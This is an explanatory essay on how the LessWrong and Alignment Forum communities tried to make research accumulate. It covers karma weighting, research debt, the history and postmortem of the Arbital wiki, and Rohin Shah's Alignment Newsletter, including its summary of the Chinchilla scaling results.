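# Review, curation and synthesis on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

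## LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and what it takes for posts to build on each other

LessWrong is a public web forum where people post and debate long essays on subjects ranging from probability and human reasoning to artificial intelligence. Much of the early writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, appeared there. The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller and more selective site for alignment research.

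Since 2015, people around the two sites have tried to make posts build on each other, so that newcomers can start from what others have already worked out. They built a wiki (Arbital), wrote a weekly newsletter, set up a yearly review of older posts, mapped the arguments, compiled databases and surveyed the field. Some of these projects still run, and others stopped after a few years. To judge them, a reader needs to know something about how the forums work, what is lost without this work, and what would count as evidence that it helped.

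### The two forums

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, began posting on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson and others. He moved to a new community blog, LessWrong, in 2009. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, the site's official account, LessWrong opened with the Sequences, a series of his daily essays that drew a large community of readers and writers.

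According to the wiki on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, activity began to decline around 2013, when Yudkowsky turned to fan fiction and Scott Alexander, another regular contributor, moved most of his writing to his own blog. By 2015 little of the earlier activity remained. In *LessWrong 2.0*, an early appeal for a revival, a member reported talking to many of the prominent writers who had left. All who replied regretted the decline and were interested in coming back together.

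Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, described what the decline had cost in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (Salamon, 2016). She argued that people working on hard problems, including AI safety, must "think together, accumulatively". To do that, they need what she called a single conversation, a place where people can build on arguments already established in common, and where someone who points out an error can expect the author to take it into account or reply. It also helps to have one body of posts that everyone can assume everyone else has read. She wrote that LessWrong used to be such a place, but that by 2016 none existed.

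The next year a team under Oliver Habryka took over the site, rebuilt it on new software and relaunched it. The project started with about $90,000 in donations and gave LessWrong its first full-time developers. Posting, voting and reading recovered, but commenting had not returned to its old level by 2019. That was a loss for Salamon's purpose, since readers mostly respond to a post in its comments.

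The Alignment Forum came out of the same effort. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a site from about 2015. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the beta launched on 10 July 2018 and the official version on 29 October 2018. The team set out the current rules in a 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Some 50 to 100 members may post and comment without approval. Anyone else can post on LessWrong, where a member can promote the post to the Alignment Forum. They can also submit it directly to the Alignment Forum and wait a few days for a decision. The two sites share a database, and whatever appears on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

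The team deliberately sets a high bar for Alignment Forum membership. Working professionally on alignment is not enough, because members can also promote other people's posts, and the team wants to trust their judgement. When a user complained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* that outsiders could not see how membership worked, an administrator replied that the team accepts almost no applications and sends out invitations in rounds. The Alignment Forum therefore has a filter that LessWrong lacks, but it applies when a post is new, and a promoted post stays promoted even if its argument is later refuted.

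### Karma, tags and sequences

Readers vote posts and comments up or down. The total is the karma of the post or comment, and an author's karma is the sum over everything they have written. A vote's weight depends on the voter's own karma. According to the site's wiki, edited by the LessWrong developer jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from a user with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which a user casts by holding the button down, is worth 1 point from a new account, 3 from a user with 100 karma, 6 at 1,000, 9 at 10,000, 13 at 100,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. The weight of a strong vote therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of karma, with each tenfold rise above 100 adding three or four points. A strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma is worth 10 points, enough to cancel opposing strong votes from ten new accounts.

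The idea behind the weighting is that people whose posts others have valued are better at spotting good posts, which may well be true. But a post's score also depends on its topic and when it was published. Few readers can judge a post on a narrow technical question, while almost everyone has a view on how the community should run itself, so posts about the community collect votes more easily. Long-standing users' votes also get heavier as their karma grows, so the same reception earns a higher score in a later year than in an earlier one. This makes scores a poor way to compare posts of different ages.

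Two other features sort the archive by subject. Users label posts with tags, and each tag has a page with a list of its posts and a short text that users can edit. On the AI Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page, for instance, the text defines distillation as making a complex subject easier to understand, and the last edit shown is from August 2020. A sequence is an ordered set of posts, like a book's chapters. Any user can make one from their own posts and other people's, and readers can vote on the sequence itself.

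### Why posts do not add up by themselves

The front page ranks posts by a formula that combines karma with age, so a post sinks over time unless it keeps getting votes. Most regular readers see a post in its first days or not at all, and that is when they vote. Old posts get many visitors in total through search engines and links, but these visitors come one at a time, and each sees the score that earlier readers left. Nobody has to re-examine a post from 2021 before citing it, and an author writing on the same subject need not mention it. Journal referees can at least demand a paragraph on earlier work, but on a forum that demand comes only if a commenter remembers the earlier post.

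The Alignment Forum team wrote in its 2021 FAQ that it hoped the forum would become "the archive and library of the field", and recommended four sequences to newcomers. In one of them, *Iterated Amplification*, Paul Christiano proposes a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check. A human answers difficult questions with the help of many copies of the current system, the next system learns to imitate the group's answers, and the cycle repeats. A good test of the forum as an archive is whether a reader who finds this idea through the FAQ in 2026 can find out if it held up.

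The list has not changed since 2021. In the comments below it, one commenter says they followed the advice literally in late 2021, started with the first item, *Embedded Agency*, and found it a confusing introduction. They ask the team to update the section. Another calls the section even more outdated, because it has nothing on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI systems) and Christiano's work now extends far beyond iterated amplification. By Salamon's standard the conversation has half worked, since readers pointed out the fault publicly but nobody fixed the text. The comments also don't answer the reader's question. Christiano may have moved on because the idea failed, or because it did well enough to build on. To find out, the reader would have to track down the later posts that discuss the proposal and weigh them against each other, and so would the next reader.

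### Curation, review and synthesis

Three kinds of work would help this reader. *Curation* means choosing which existing work deserves attention, so that good posts don't go unnoticed. Examples are the FAQ's reading list, a member's decision to promote a post and a user's decision to put it into a sequence. *Review* means judging, some time after publication, whether a piece of work has held up. Without it, a post keeps its first-week score indefinitely, and a refuted post looks just like a confirmed one. *Synthesis* means combining many pieces of work into one account, map or model, so that each reader doesn't have to assemble them alone.

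Review, curation and synthesis can each be done without the others. People often confuse them, which is understandable because a yearly "best of" list does some of each. The FAQ's list is curation that nobody has reviewed for five years. A careful review of fifty posts gives the reader fifty verdicts but doesn't show how the posts fit together. And someone can write a clear synthesis of a research agenda, meaning a cluster of papers and people with shared methods or aims, without judging whether the agenda is any good.

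The forums' software helps mostly with curation, through promotion, tags and sequences. Review has had its own procedure since 2019, when Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs both sites, began an annual review to pick out their best posts. Synthesis has mostly depended on volunteers. Alex Zhu synthesized Christiano's ideas in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Lightcone lists among the best work on the site and which would save a reader in 2026 a good deal of time. The editable texts on tag pages were a natural place for more synthesis, but a text that nobody has edited since 2020 doesn't cover later work.

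### Research debt

Researchers in other fields had already asked why so little of this work gets done. In their essay *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) apply the programmers' notion of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but create more work later, to science in general. The forum's tag page on distillation quotes the essay at length. They define research debt as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor". Interpretive labor is the effort of getting an idea from one person's head into another's. An author can do most of this work, or do the minimum and leave readers to struggle.

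Their argument turns on how the two costs grow. Suppose *N* people all want to understand each other's work. Each explains their own ideas once, at a cost that does not depend on *N*, and each has to understand the ideas of the other *N* − 1. The cost per person therefore comes to about

*a* + *bN*

where *a* is the effort a person puts into explaining and *b* the effort it takes to understand one colleague. Over the whole group that makes *aN* + *bN*². As the group grows the second term takes over, and past some size nobody can keep up. People then specialise in narrower areas and the field breaks into pieces. More effort on explanation raises *a* and lowers *b*, so it pays off better the larger the group. Olah offers his own blog as an example: with over 100,000 readers for an average post, one second saved per reader adds up to about 30 hours.

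The formula also makes it fairly clear why this work doesn't get done, though Olah and Carter emphasize other reasons. Suppose a hundred people each need an hour to understand a confusing post, and twenty hours' work on a better explanation would cut this to half an hour. Readers would save fifty hours in total, but the person who wrote the explanation would lose twenty. Olah and Carter think that plenty of researchers would gladly do it anyway, but that they lack a career path, places to learn the craft, role models, and colleagues who regard the result as a real research contribution. The task is also hard to delegate, since a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much understanding as the discovery did. A single textbook author would be spread too thin to do this for every idea.

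There is some sign of the same preference on the Alignment Forum. During the 2018 beta, the team asked 34 people what they wanted to see, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). New theoretical research averaged 4.4, and attempts to explain or summarise earlier research averaged 3.7. The sample is small and 3.7 is still fairly high, but the gap suggests that someone choosing between the two would expect a warmer welcome for new work. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, argues that in research generally, explanation has fallen further behind the production of knowledge, and calls for a deliberate effort to turn technical work into its most accessible forms.

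Research debt is only part of what goes wrong on a forum. Olah and Carter write about ideas that are worth understanding but badly explained. A reader in 2026 may understand iterated amplification well and still not know whether to believe in it. A better explanation of a mistaken idea will spread the mistake faster, so a forum needs review as well as distillation.

### Four grades of uptake

Every project of this kind took somebody months or years, and its makers naturally say it was useful. *Uptake* is the evidence that later work used the project. It comes in four grades: people read the project, cited it, reused its text or data, or acted differently because of it.

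Page views, subscriber counts and self-reports are evidence for the first grade. A subscriber count is weak evidence even for that, because it counts people who once signed up, some of whom delete what they receive unopened. Self-reports are weaker evidence than they look. Lightcone's page quotes a reader who said Zhu's post first made them feel they understood Christiano's agenda. This shows that the reader read the post and liked it, but not that their understanding was correct or led to anything. People who answer surveys or send in praise also tend to be those who cared most in the first place.

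Citation is easy to check because the later work contains the reference or link. Below Salamon's post is a list of more than twenty later posts that link to it, dated from November 2016 to September 2019. They include the plan for LessWrong's relaunch, which is the kind of use one would hope for, but also three instalments of a literature library on wild animal welfare and a post on making decisions with spreadsheets. A link can mark agreement, dispute or courtesy, and all three add equally to the count.

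To show that a later product reuses earlier work, one has to find the earlier text or data in it. The Alignment Forum's tag page on distillation, which includes a long passage from Olah and Carter, is a small example. The same test applies when somebody builds a dataset out of forum posts or trains a language model on such a dataset. Reuse does not require reading, since a program can copy ten thousand posts that no one involved has opened.

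The last grade is the hardest to show. It takes a record, preferably from the time, that connects a particular decision to the work, and some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different. Salamon's post comes about as close as anything from these early years. In the comments she proposed giving one user, Vaniver, sole authority over LessWrong. Others seconded her, and she offered to approach the people who controlled the site. Vaniver had that authority by September 2017, when the relaunch got under way. These dated public records make it likely that the post mattered, but the revival might have happened anyway, since others had called for one before she wrote. A survey answer such as "this changed my research" is much weaker evidence, because it relies on memory, usually doesn't identify a decision that anyone could look up, and doesn't show what the person would have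 done otherwise. If it does identify a decision, the evidence is the record of that decision, which the answer only helps to find.

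## Arbital, the wiki of 2015 to 2017, and its return in 2025

Arbital was a website for explaining difficult subjects, chiefly mathematics and AI alignment, in short linked pages that its software could arrange differently for each reader. Eliezer Yudkowsky designed it, and Alexei Andreev, a programmer, built it and ran it as a for-profit startup from January 2015 to the end of 2017. The fullest account is Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018). He wrote it from memory and warns that some dates are fuzzy, but Yudkowsky and the two other members of the team read it before he posted it.

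### The plan

Yudkowsky pitched the idea for Arbital to Andreev in the summer of 2014, as software for mapping knowledge. Andreev looked up similar projects, found many, almost all defunct, and said no. In January 2015, he was struggling to find a startup idea and returned to this one. He trusted Yudkowsky's track record and thought that at worst he would build a tool useful only to Yudkowsky.

From then on Yudkowsky decided what the site should do and Andreev wrote the code. Andreev wanted to show users a small version quickly, but Yudkowsky thought people couldn't give useful feedback on something they had never seen working. Around April 2015 Andreev showed some people what he had, and they found it interesting but perhaps not for them. He thought this was because the full idea was hard to explain, and kept going.

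By the summer he understood the whole plan, which had five parts. The first was *explanations*, a better Wikipedia with a page for each concept and a reading order suited to each reader. *Debate* would add comments and blog posts, and keep the discussion of a topic in one place. *Notifications* would alert readers to new pages and replies, and writers to comments and proposed edits. *Rating* had to identify good pages and comments even when people tried to game the scores. *Karma* would do the same for users and determine what each of them could do, including whether a good reputation in mathematics should count in art. Later that year Yudkowsky described the design in a 55-page document. Explanations would have given the forums the synthesis they lacked, and rating would have given them something close to continuous review. But rating and karma, the parts most likely to reward people for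 writing, were to be built last.

At the end of 2015 the team opened a private beta to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. For many months, Yudkowsky was the only person there who used it. A designer who helped with the interface kept urging Andreev to drop features. Andreev later decided that this advice had pointed to a deep problem, since the site had too many features, many of which nobody used.

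### Pages that teach and pages that require

The basic unit was the *requisite*, a page that a reader might need to understand before reading another. According to Arbital's help page, the site recorded each requisite as "not known", "known" or "wanted" for each reader, starting with "not known". Readers could mark a page as understood or acquire the requisites it taught by working through it, and a questionnaire usually set the "wanted" state. Authors specified which requisites each of their pages required and which it taught.

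Arbital's help page on paths describes how the software could build a reading list from these records. Suppose a reader wants to understand integrals, and the page on integrals requires derivatives. The software starts with the requisites the reader wants and drops any they already know. For each one left, it finds a page that teaches it. If several do, a scoring function chooses between them, favoring the page with the fewest requirements, other things being equal. The software then handles that page's requirements in the same way, so it adds derivatives to the list unless the reader knows them, and does the same for whatever the page on derivatives requires. Once nothing is missing, it flattens the resulting tree into a sequence where each page follows the pages that teach what it requires. If two pages require each other, it breaks the loop arbitrarily.

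This depends on authors accurately declaring what each page requires and teaches. If an author forgets to list a requirement, readers reach the page too early. Two pages that both claim to teach derivatives count as interchangeable, even if most readers learn nothing from one of them.

Authors could also vary the text of a single page by hiding a paragraph from readers who had already seen its content, or by swapping formulas for words. For larger differences they could use *lenses*, alternative versions of a page that readers saw as tabs, such as a formal definition for mathematicians beside a slow introduction with pictures. Arbital's guide to lenses gives the example of a rambling page with 150 likes about a television series. Someone writes a new lens, which gets 200 likes in a week and soon becomes the main version. A better explanation could therefore take over the address that people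 already linked to, which a new forum post cannot do. The guide rules out using lenses to disagree with a page. Someone who thought a page was wrong could vote against it or write a separate one.

### One route through Bayes' rule

Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule, the law of probability that governs how far evidence should change a belief, to show what these features could do. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* opens by asking readers which of four descriptions fits them best. Each answer marks only two requisites as wanted or not, one for the rule's different forms and one for its implications.

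| The reader wants | Different forms | Implications | Length of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basic understanding | no | no | 3 pages |
| The basics at speed, with algebra | yes | no | 1 page |
| The basics and why the rule matters | no | yes | 8 pages |
| Everything | yes | yes | 12 pages |

A reader who chooses the basic understanding starts with a problem about a nurse screening patients for an invented illness, Diseasitis. Of the patients, 20% are sick, and a test strip turns black for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The problem is to find the probability that a patient with a black strip is sick. The page on frequency diagrams solves it by counting patients. Among 100 patients, 20 are sick, of whom 18 turn the strip black, and 80 are healthy, of whom 24 do. So 18 of the 42 black strips belong to sick patients, which is 3/7, or about 43%.

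The next page, Yudkowsky's *Waterfall diagrams and relative odds* (2016), solves the same problem with water. A red stream of 20 gallons a second and a blue one of 80 pour over a waterfall, and 90% of the red water and 30% of the blue reach the pool below. Only the ratios matter. The streams start at 1 : 4, red water is three times as likely to get through, and so the pool holds red and blue water at 3 : 4. Three parts in seven are red. The last page of the route states the general rule, that the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equal the posterior odds. For two hypotheses *H* and *K* and a piece of evidence *e*:

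P(*H*) / P(*K*) × P(*e* | *H*) / P(*e* | *K*) = P(*H* | *e*) / P(*K* | *e*)

The equation holds because P(*H*) × P(*e* | *H*) is the probability that *H* and *e* are both true. Dividing this by P(*e*) gives P(*H* | *e*), and dividing the top and bottom of a ratio by the same number leaves it unchanged.

Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* covers all this, with the proof, on one page for readers in a hurry, then extends it to more than two hypotheses. In its example, half the coins in a bathtub are fair, a third come up heads 25% of the time, and a sixth come up heads 75% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips heads, tails, heads. The prior odds are 3 : 2 : 1. Each head multiplies them by 2 : 1 : 3 and each tail by 2 : 3 : 1, giving 24 : 6 : 9, so the probability that the coin is fair is 8/13, about 62%.

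The markup of the waterfall page shows that its text changed with the reader's route. Readers who came from the frequency diagrams saw a reminder that this was the same problem as before, while those who came from elsewhere saw the full problem. The last paragraph introduced the odds form as the next topic only if it was still ahead on the reader's path.

Some readers still got stuck, and comments below the page show that several had trouble with the step from odds of 3 : 4 to a probability of 3/7. One wrote that the conversion was unclear, and another worked out the answer halfway through typing the question. None of the four opening answers records whether a reader is comfortable with ratios, so the software had no basis for offering these readers an extra page. The guide also seems to have made little use of the general procedure, because its writers typed out the page lists for the routes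 themselves.

### Mathematics, then claims

Around April 2016, Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined the team, which now focused mainly on intuitive explanations of mathematics. Its first priority was still to explain AI safety, but it thought that a site about AI safety alone, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never become widely used or trusted. In *Author's guide to Arbital*, Andreev (2016) invited people to write about any concept they would be excited to explain. New pages stayed unlisted until Arbital's mathematics community had reviewed and accepted them. Contributors who had made a few good edits could change most pages directly.

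The team invited writers, held a writing party, and built a small community on Slack with the help of Eric Bruylant, who had worked with Wikipedia's community. At its peak, Arbital had about a dozen regular writers, each producing a few pages a week. Andreev recalls 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came from Yudkowsky's old essay on Bayes' theorem, which now carried a notice sending visitors to the new guide. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote a guide to logarithms, and the team hoped that a steady run of such guides would attract a following. But good guides took a very long time to write, and few people could write them or would do it unpaid.

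Meanwhile the programmers kept reworking the requisite system, partly because Yudkowsky was never satisfied with it. They had about 30 pages to test it on, too few to settle their arguments about how it should behave. Arbital's advice to authors includes the admission that "we're still figuring out how to use the tool we built".

In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom, according to Andreev, invested because of Yudkowsky. At about the same time, the team decided that things were going badly. It relied on Yudkowsky to choose and design features, but he was not in the office every day and often overruled what the others built on their own. The other three took over the decisions and kept him as an adviser.

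They then skipped ahead to debate, which they built around *claims*, pages that each stated one proposition and let users enter a probability or a degree of agreement. Bloggers could put claims into their posts and reuse other people's, so that anyone could see where people agreed and disagreed. In December 2016, alexei and Eric B proposed this in *Arbital as single conversational locus* as the answer to Anna Salamon's appeal for one shared place to argue. They had money for at least a year of experiments and planned to admit people to a closed beta a few at a time. Their best guess was that Arbital would eventually become LessWrong's official replacement.

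Claims on Arbital were hard to word precisely. One surviving claim is that well-specified claims are "significantly more useful", which a footnote defines as at least 30% more valuable to people who share models. A commenter objected that this did not make much sense, and the claim's author conceded that removing the ambiguity had been harder than expected. Such ambiguity affects the whole scheme, because users who vote 30% and 70% on a claim may not disagree if they read it differently. In *A clarification period for claims is net positive for Arbital*, Eric B considered adding a period for fixing the wording before people vote. This would slow things down, and if authors could edit their claims, they could also change what others had voted for.

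Early in 2017 Andreev burned out and took a month off. When he came back he no longer believed in the plan. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to stay with it, and both left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on what he describes as Tumblr for mathematicians, a blogging site where each person could run several channels on different topics. He emailed more than 100 mathematics bloggers and got a good number of enthusiastic replies, but by the summer he could hardly bring himself to work on it. LessWrong relaunched in September. At the end of the year Andreev gave up and began to close the company, and the software was to go to MIRI.

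### What went wrong, and whether they could have known

Andreev's main diagnosis is that too few people wanted to write for Arbital. Almost everyone he asked wanted intuitive explanations of mathematics, but it took him some time to see that they wanted to read them, not write them. Similarly, people wished for better arguments online but would not do the work of mapping them, and he recognised the same reluctance in himself. He also complains that the only serious user was the designer, Yudkowsky. Very few people write explanations on Yudkowsky's scale, so features that suited him were poor evidence of what others would use, and even he did not use some of them. Andreev thinks he should have sought users as soon as he had something to show them, for instance by moving MIRI's existing research forum onto Arbital.

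Commenters on the postmortem appreciated the effort but criticized the method. One with startup experience listed assumptions that the team could have checked before building much. It could have asked people to write for free to see whether they would, and it could have tested whether the reading experience was better by having Yudkowsky write something and coding the pages by hand in a week. Another commenter observed that every version of Arbital depended on many people writing, and that each time the team tested this assumption, it put a lot of work into getting evidence against it.

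I think they are right about how much time the project took. Andreev spent three years, and two other engineers spent most of a year each, on a product whose weak point was visible by the middle of 2016. But a quick test would have helped only if it was the right one. People were warm about a mathematics site when the team merely asked them about it, so a survey would have been misleading. The team would have learned something only by asking people to write an actual page, and even then the answer might have been a polite maybe. One commenter received that request in 2016, promised to think about it, and never made more than a few small edits.

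This commenter happily answered questions on Math StackExchange, where someone asks, someone else explains, and thanks and votes follow quickly. In their account, an Arbital page had no particular reader to write for and brought little credit. Contributors to a sequence had to either rely on other people's pages or write the whole sequence and keep all of it in mind at once. An early organiser of the Czech Wikipedia added that volunteers there stay because of colleagues, feedback, rank and even power, and that he saw almost no sign that Arbital had considered these. Andreev largely agreed, but said that Bruylant had done some of this work part-time. The evidence suggests that few people will write isolated parts of somebody else's course for free, but it doesn't show that they won't write reference works for free.

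Andreev still defended the design. He thought Arbital was good software and one of the best places to write an explanation, and that no similar project had been nearly as ambitious. He told one critic that a working product would have let the team try many ideas, but it got to try only a few. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that his design had included incentives for writers from the start, but the team ran out of time before building them. He added that he had never predicted that the versions it did build would attract many users. Andreev estimated that the team built about 15% of the full vision.

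The complete Arbital therefore remains untested, as several commenters noticed, and some wanted another attempt. Oliver Habryka, who worked at Arbital for a while before he led LessWrong's relaunch, was sceptical. Neither the written notes nor several long conversations with Yudkowsky had helped anyone understand the design well enough to avoid proposing things Yudkowsky thought were very bad ideas. The design might have worked, but a team can't build it at a startup's pace if only one busy person can say whether each part is right, and that counts against it.

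### Copies of the text, and the import

The website stayed online but got worse. Borhanian found it too slow to use and published a copy as plain web pages, along with the code, in *Arbital Scrape V2*. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, hosted a mirror that loaded quickly but lacked many features, including the choice between lenses. By 2024 the original site's search was broken, and Habryka was considering moving everything to LessWrong.

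He raised this with the essayist Gwern, who published the exchange as *Proposal* (2024). Gwern warned that wikis with several versions of each page nearly always fail, giving Arbital as an example, because so few people edit a wiki that the parallel versions end up thin and abandoned. In Gwern's view, the wikis that last have one agreed version of each page, written mostly by a small group. Gwern suggested keeping the agreed version and letting users attach their own signed entries beneath it.

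LessWrong's team worked with MIRI to import Arbital in February 2025. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words for Arbital, mostly on alignment. Users can now create lenses, write summaries that appear when a reader hovers over a link, make claims, and leave red links to unwritten pages. They can also "like" a page, which affects its place on LessWrong's Concepts page but not anyone's karma. Reading paths and prerequisites, the feature that took the team longest and that Arbital advertised most, were also imported, but they are read-only and appear only on the old pages.

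Arbital's lenses were for readers with different backgrounds, whereas LessWrong describes its lenses as "opinionated tabs". A commenter writing from the team's side explains that an expert who rewrites a Wikipedia page usually meets an editor attached to the old text, but an expert can add a lens without touching the old text, and the lens can still overtake it. This goes some way towards Gwern's signed entries. The commenter also concedes that a wiki first has to get anyone to care about it.

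The team also selected about twenty Arbital pages for a LessWrong sequence, ordered so that a newcomer can start at the top without missing any major prerequisite. It chose them by its own taste, paid test readers to comment on the choice, and put longer or more specialised pages into a second tier. It notes that neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI has endorsed the selection. Test readers can tell whether a page is clear and absorbing, but not whether its argument has held up since 2016.

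### Who used it

There is decent evidence that people read the Bayes guide. A blogger looking for an explainer for a friend found Yudkowsky's old essay and followed its notice to Arbital. The resulting post, *Back to Basics* (2018), praised the guide for fitting the explanation to the reader's experience. A commenter on the postmortem had given up on the subject before learning it from the guide, as did the commenter's daughter. Both accounts come from satisfied readers who chose to write in, so they may not be typical. Andreev could not tell whether readers liked Arbital's format or just Yudkowsky's writing. The hand-coded version that the commenter proposed would have helped to separate the two.

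The alignment pages drew less attention. In 2018 a commenter searched LessWrong for links to Arbital and found none outside the site's old wiki, though another user pointed to one in a post of their own. A third rated the pages above almost anything else for making AI safety concrete. Yudkowsky could easily have found more readers by sharing the best essays on Facebook, and one commenter guessed that he was holding back until the product was ready. If so, the essays missed out on readers for years, because the product was never ready and they got no real promotion until 2025. LessWrong's post of the selected sequence that year earned over 200 karma. One of the site's curators wrote that they had gained a crisper grasp of familiar ideas such as corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, and had learned the idea of epistemic efficiency from the pages.

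Vocabulary is an imperfect guide to Arbital's influence on research. Arbital's pages on the orthogonality thesis (the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal) and on corrigibility explain terms that were already in circulation when Arbital began, so their use in a later paper is not evidence of Arbital's influence. Names that the articles introduced are better evidence, such as "Goodhart's Curse" for what happens when strong optimisation seeks out the errors in a measure of value. But even these names miss some of the influence and can mislead about the rest. Arbital used "context disaster" for good behaviour in training that fails in use, but LessWrong's editors note that people would now call this misgeneralization. The editors also count "pivotal act" among the ideas that people misunderstand, so its spread is poor evidence that anyone read the definition.

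Reuse is easier to establish, since LessWrong has the text and has adopted parts of the design. In 2018 one of its developers commented on Andreev's postmortem about having to resist building link previews and claims right away. By the time of the import, the site had link previews and had already tried interactive predictions, which the import brought back as claims. About two dozen later posts and comments, up to 2023, link to the postmortem. They include grant recommendations, an outside evaluation of another community's wiki, and lists of ambitious projects that failed.

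Early activity on the imported wiki came mostly from the people who run it. When a user complained that a page with 136 posts under its tag sat far down the new Concepts page, a team member replied that much of the ranking so far came from likes that he and his colleague Ben Pace had given in one pass. Only administrators could sort pages into categories. Users asked for a feed of recent changes, which Wikipedia's editors use to find and encourage each other, and for a way to list the articles a person had worked on. An earlier scheme for rewarding good edits with votes had not worked. LessWrong's history page now records changes to lenses and summaries as well as to the main text, so anyone can count how many of a page's editors since 2025 come from outside the team.

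## The Alignment Newsletter, 2018 to 2022

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email with summaries of new research on AI alignment and opinions about it. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018, while he was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote most of its 173 issues. Arbital had closed a few months earlier because it had too few writers, but the newsletter needed only one, and Shah was already doing much of the work for himself.

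The newsletter grew out of a CHAI seminar where someone proposed that members take turns finding new papers and sending them round. Shah already collected papers and summarised them in his own notes, so he offered to do it alone. For a little under two months, he sent it only to his colleagues. By the fourth internal issue he found he couldn't summarise every link, so he began sending some without summaries.

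Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, explains why he was careful about making the newsletter public. He thought that people have limited willingness to try new things, and that if a few alignment newsletters had already started and failed, readers would expect the next one to fail and wouldn't subscribe. He therefore promised himself that he would keep going for at least six months, as long as other people found it valuable. By 2019 he treated this as a rolling promise, so that if he decided to stop, he would write for three more months while he worked out what should happen to the newsletter.

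### The spreadsheet behind the email

Shah asked readers to think of him as "the guy who maintains a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" and mails out a list of the changes every week. Each row held a paper or post with its category, its summary, the summariser's name, and often an opinion. A script turned the week's new rows into the email. It stopped with an error if a row had an opinion but no summary, or if it didn't recognise the summariser's name. Shah had written the script himself, so he could change it easily. When Richard Ngo joined as a second writer in September 2018, Shah added a column and edited a few lines of code. Later he added a tag that looked up an earlier entry and inserted a link to it.

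He recommended the spreadsheet for literature reviews, since a researcher could go to a category and use the summaries to decide what to read in full. Someone who came across a new paper could search for its title and read what he had written about it before opening it. The spreadsheet also helped people find writing on ideas that had never reached the academic journals, for which Google Scholar is little help. He used it a couple of times a week, often to remind himself what he had thought of a paper.

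Posts on a forum get harder to find as they age, but in the spreadsheet an entry from 2018 was as easy to find as one from the previous week. The spreadsheet had little from before 2018, though. It also had little on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, because Shah found that work hard to understand. He admitted that the categories made more sense to him than they would to anyone else.

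Xiaohu Zhu translated issues of the newsletter into Mandarin. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read issues aloud for the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, which ran for at least 100 episodes.

### One issue, and two kinds of summary

The last issue, number 173, is fairly typical. It opens with highlights, followed by technical work on alignment, other progress in AI, and news, which in this issue consists of job advertisements. Each entry names the paper, its authors and the writer of the summary. Any opinion comes after the summary, under its writer's name, so readers can distinguish a paper's findings from Shah's view of them.

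The first highlight is Gopher, a family of language models (AI systems trained on text) from the company DeepMind. The largest has 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Shah reports that it beat the previous best result on 100 of 124 tasks, but he was more interested in how the models compared with each other. DeepMind had trained them all on the same amount of text, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. Bigger models did much better on medicine, science and the humanities, but hardly better, or even worse, on mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense.

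The second highlight concerns Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model. The question is how to spend a fixed budget of computation, since a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. Shah writes *C* for the computation, *N* for the number of parameters and *D* for the amount of data, and supposes that the best choices grow as powers of the budget:

*N* = *k*₁*C*ᵃ and *D* = *k*₂*C*ᵇ

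Each pass through the model takes compute proportional to *N*, and the number of passes is proportional to *D*, so *C* is proportional to *N* × *D*. The two exponents must therefore add up to 1. To estimate them, the researchers fixed a value of *C*, trained models of different sizes within it, and recorded how well each predicted text. They fitted a parabola to the errors and took its lowest point as the best size for that value of *C*. They repeated this for other values of *C* and fitted a curve through the best sizes, which gave *a* = 0.49. Two other methods gave 0.5 and 0.46.

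Shah rounds this to a half. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model roughly 3.2 times as large (the square root of 10) and use 3.2 times as much data. An earlier paper had put *a* at 0.74, which would make the model 5.5 times as large with only 1.8 times as much data. By the new estimate, existing models had been trained on too little text. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on four times as much data, so it took the same computation, and it did better on a wide range of measures.

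In his commentary, Shah considers what this means for forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. Anyone who extrapolates from past progress should expect it sooner, since developers can now get more from the same budget. But one well-known forecasting model estimates the cost of training a system from the number of parameters it would need. That cost has gone up because a model of any given size now needs more data, so the predicted date moves later if nothing else in the forecast changes. He adds that it isn't obvious whether the required size should change as well.

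In 2021 Shah distinguished two kinds of summary. An *advertisement* gives the problem and the results without fully explaining how the researchers got them, so that readers can decide whether to open the paper. An *explanation* also conveys the insights that made the results possible, so readers may not need the paper. The Chinchilla entry is an explanation, though Shah notes that readers can skip the quantitative details and go straight to the opinion. The same issue has an advertisement for Charlie Rogers-Smith's guide to careers in alignment. Shah writes that the guide is very detailed, that he strongly recommends it to anyone considering such a career, and that he now prefers it to his own list of answers, but he doesn't include any of its advice.

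He moved towards explanations over the years. In the terms of Olah and Carter's essay on research debt, a good explanation makes the right paper easier to understand, whereas a good advertisement saves people from struggling with the wrong one. Explanations take longer to write, and mistakes in them do more harm because fewer readers go on to the original.

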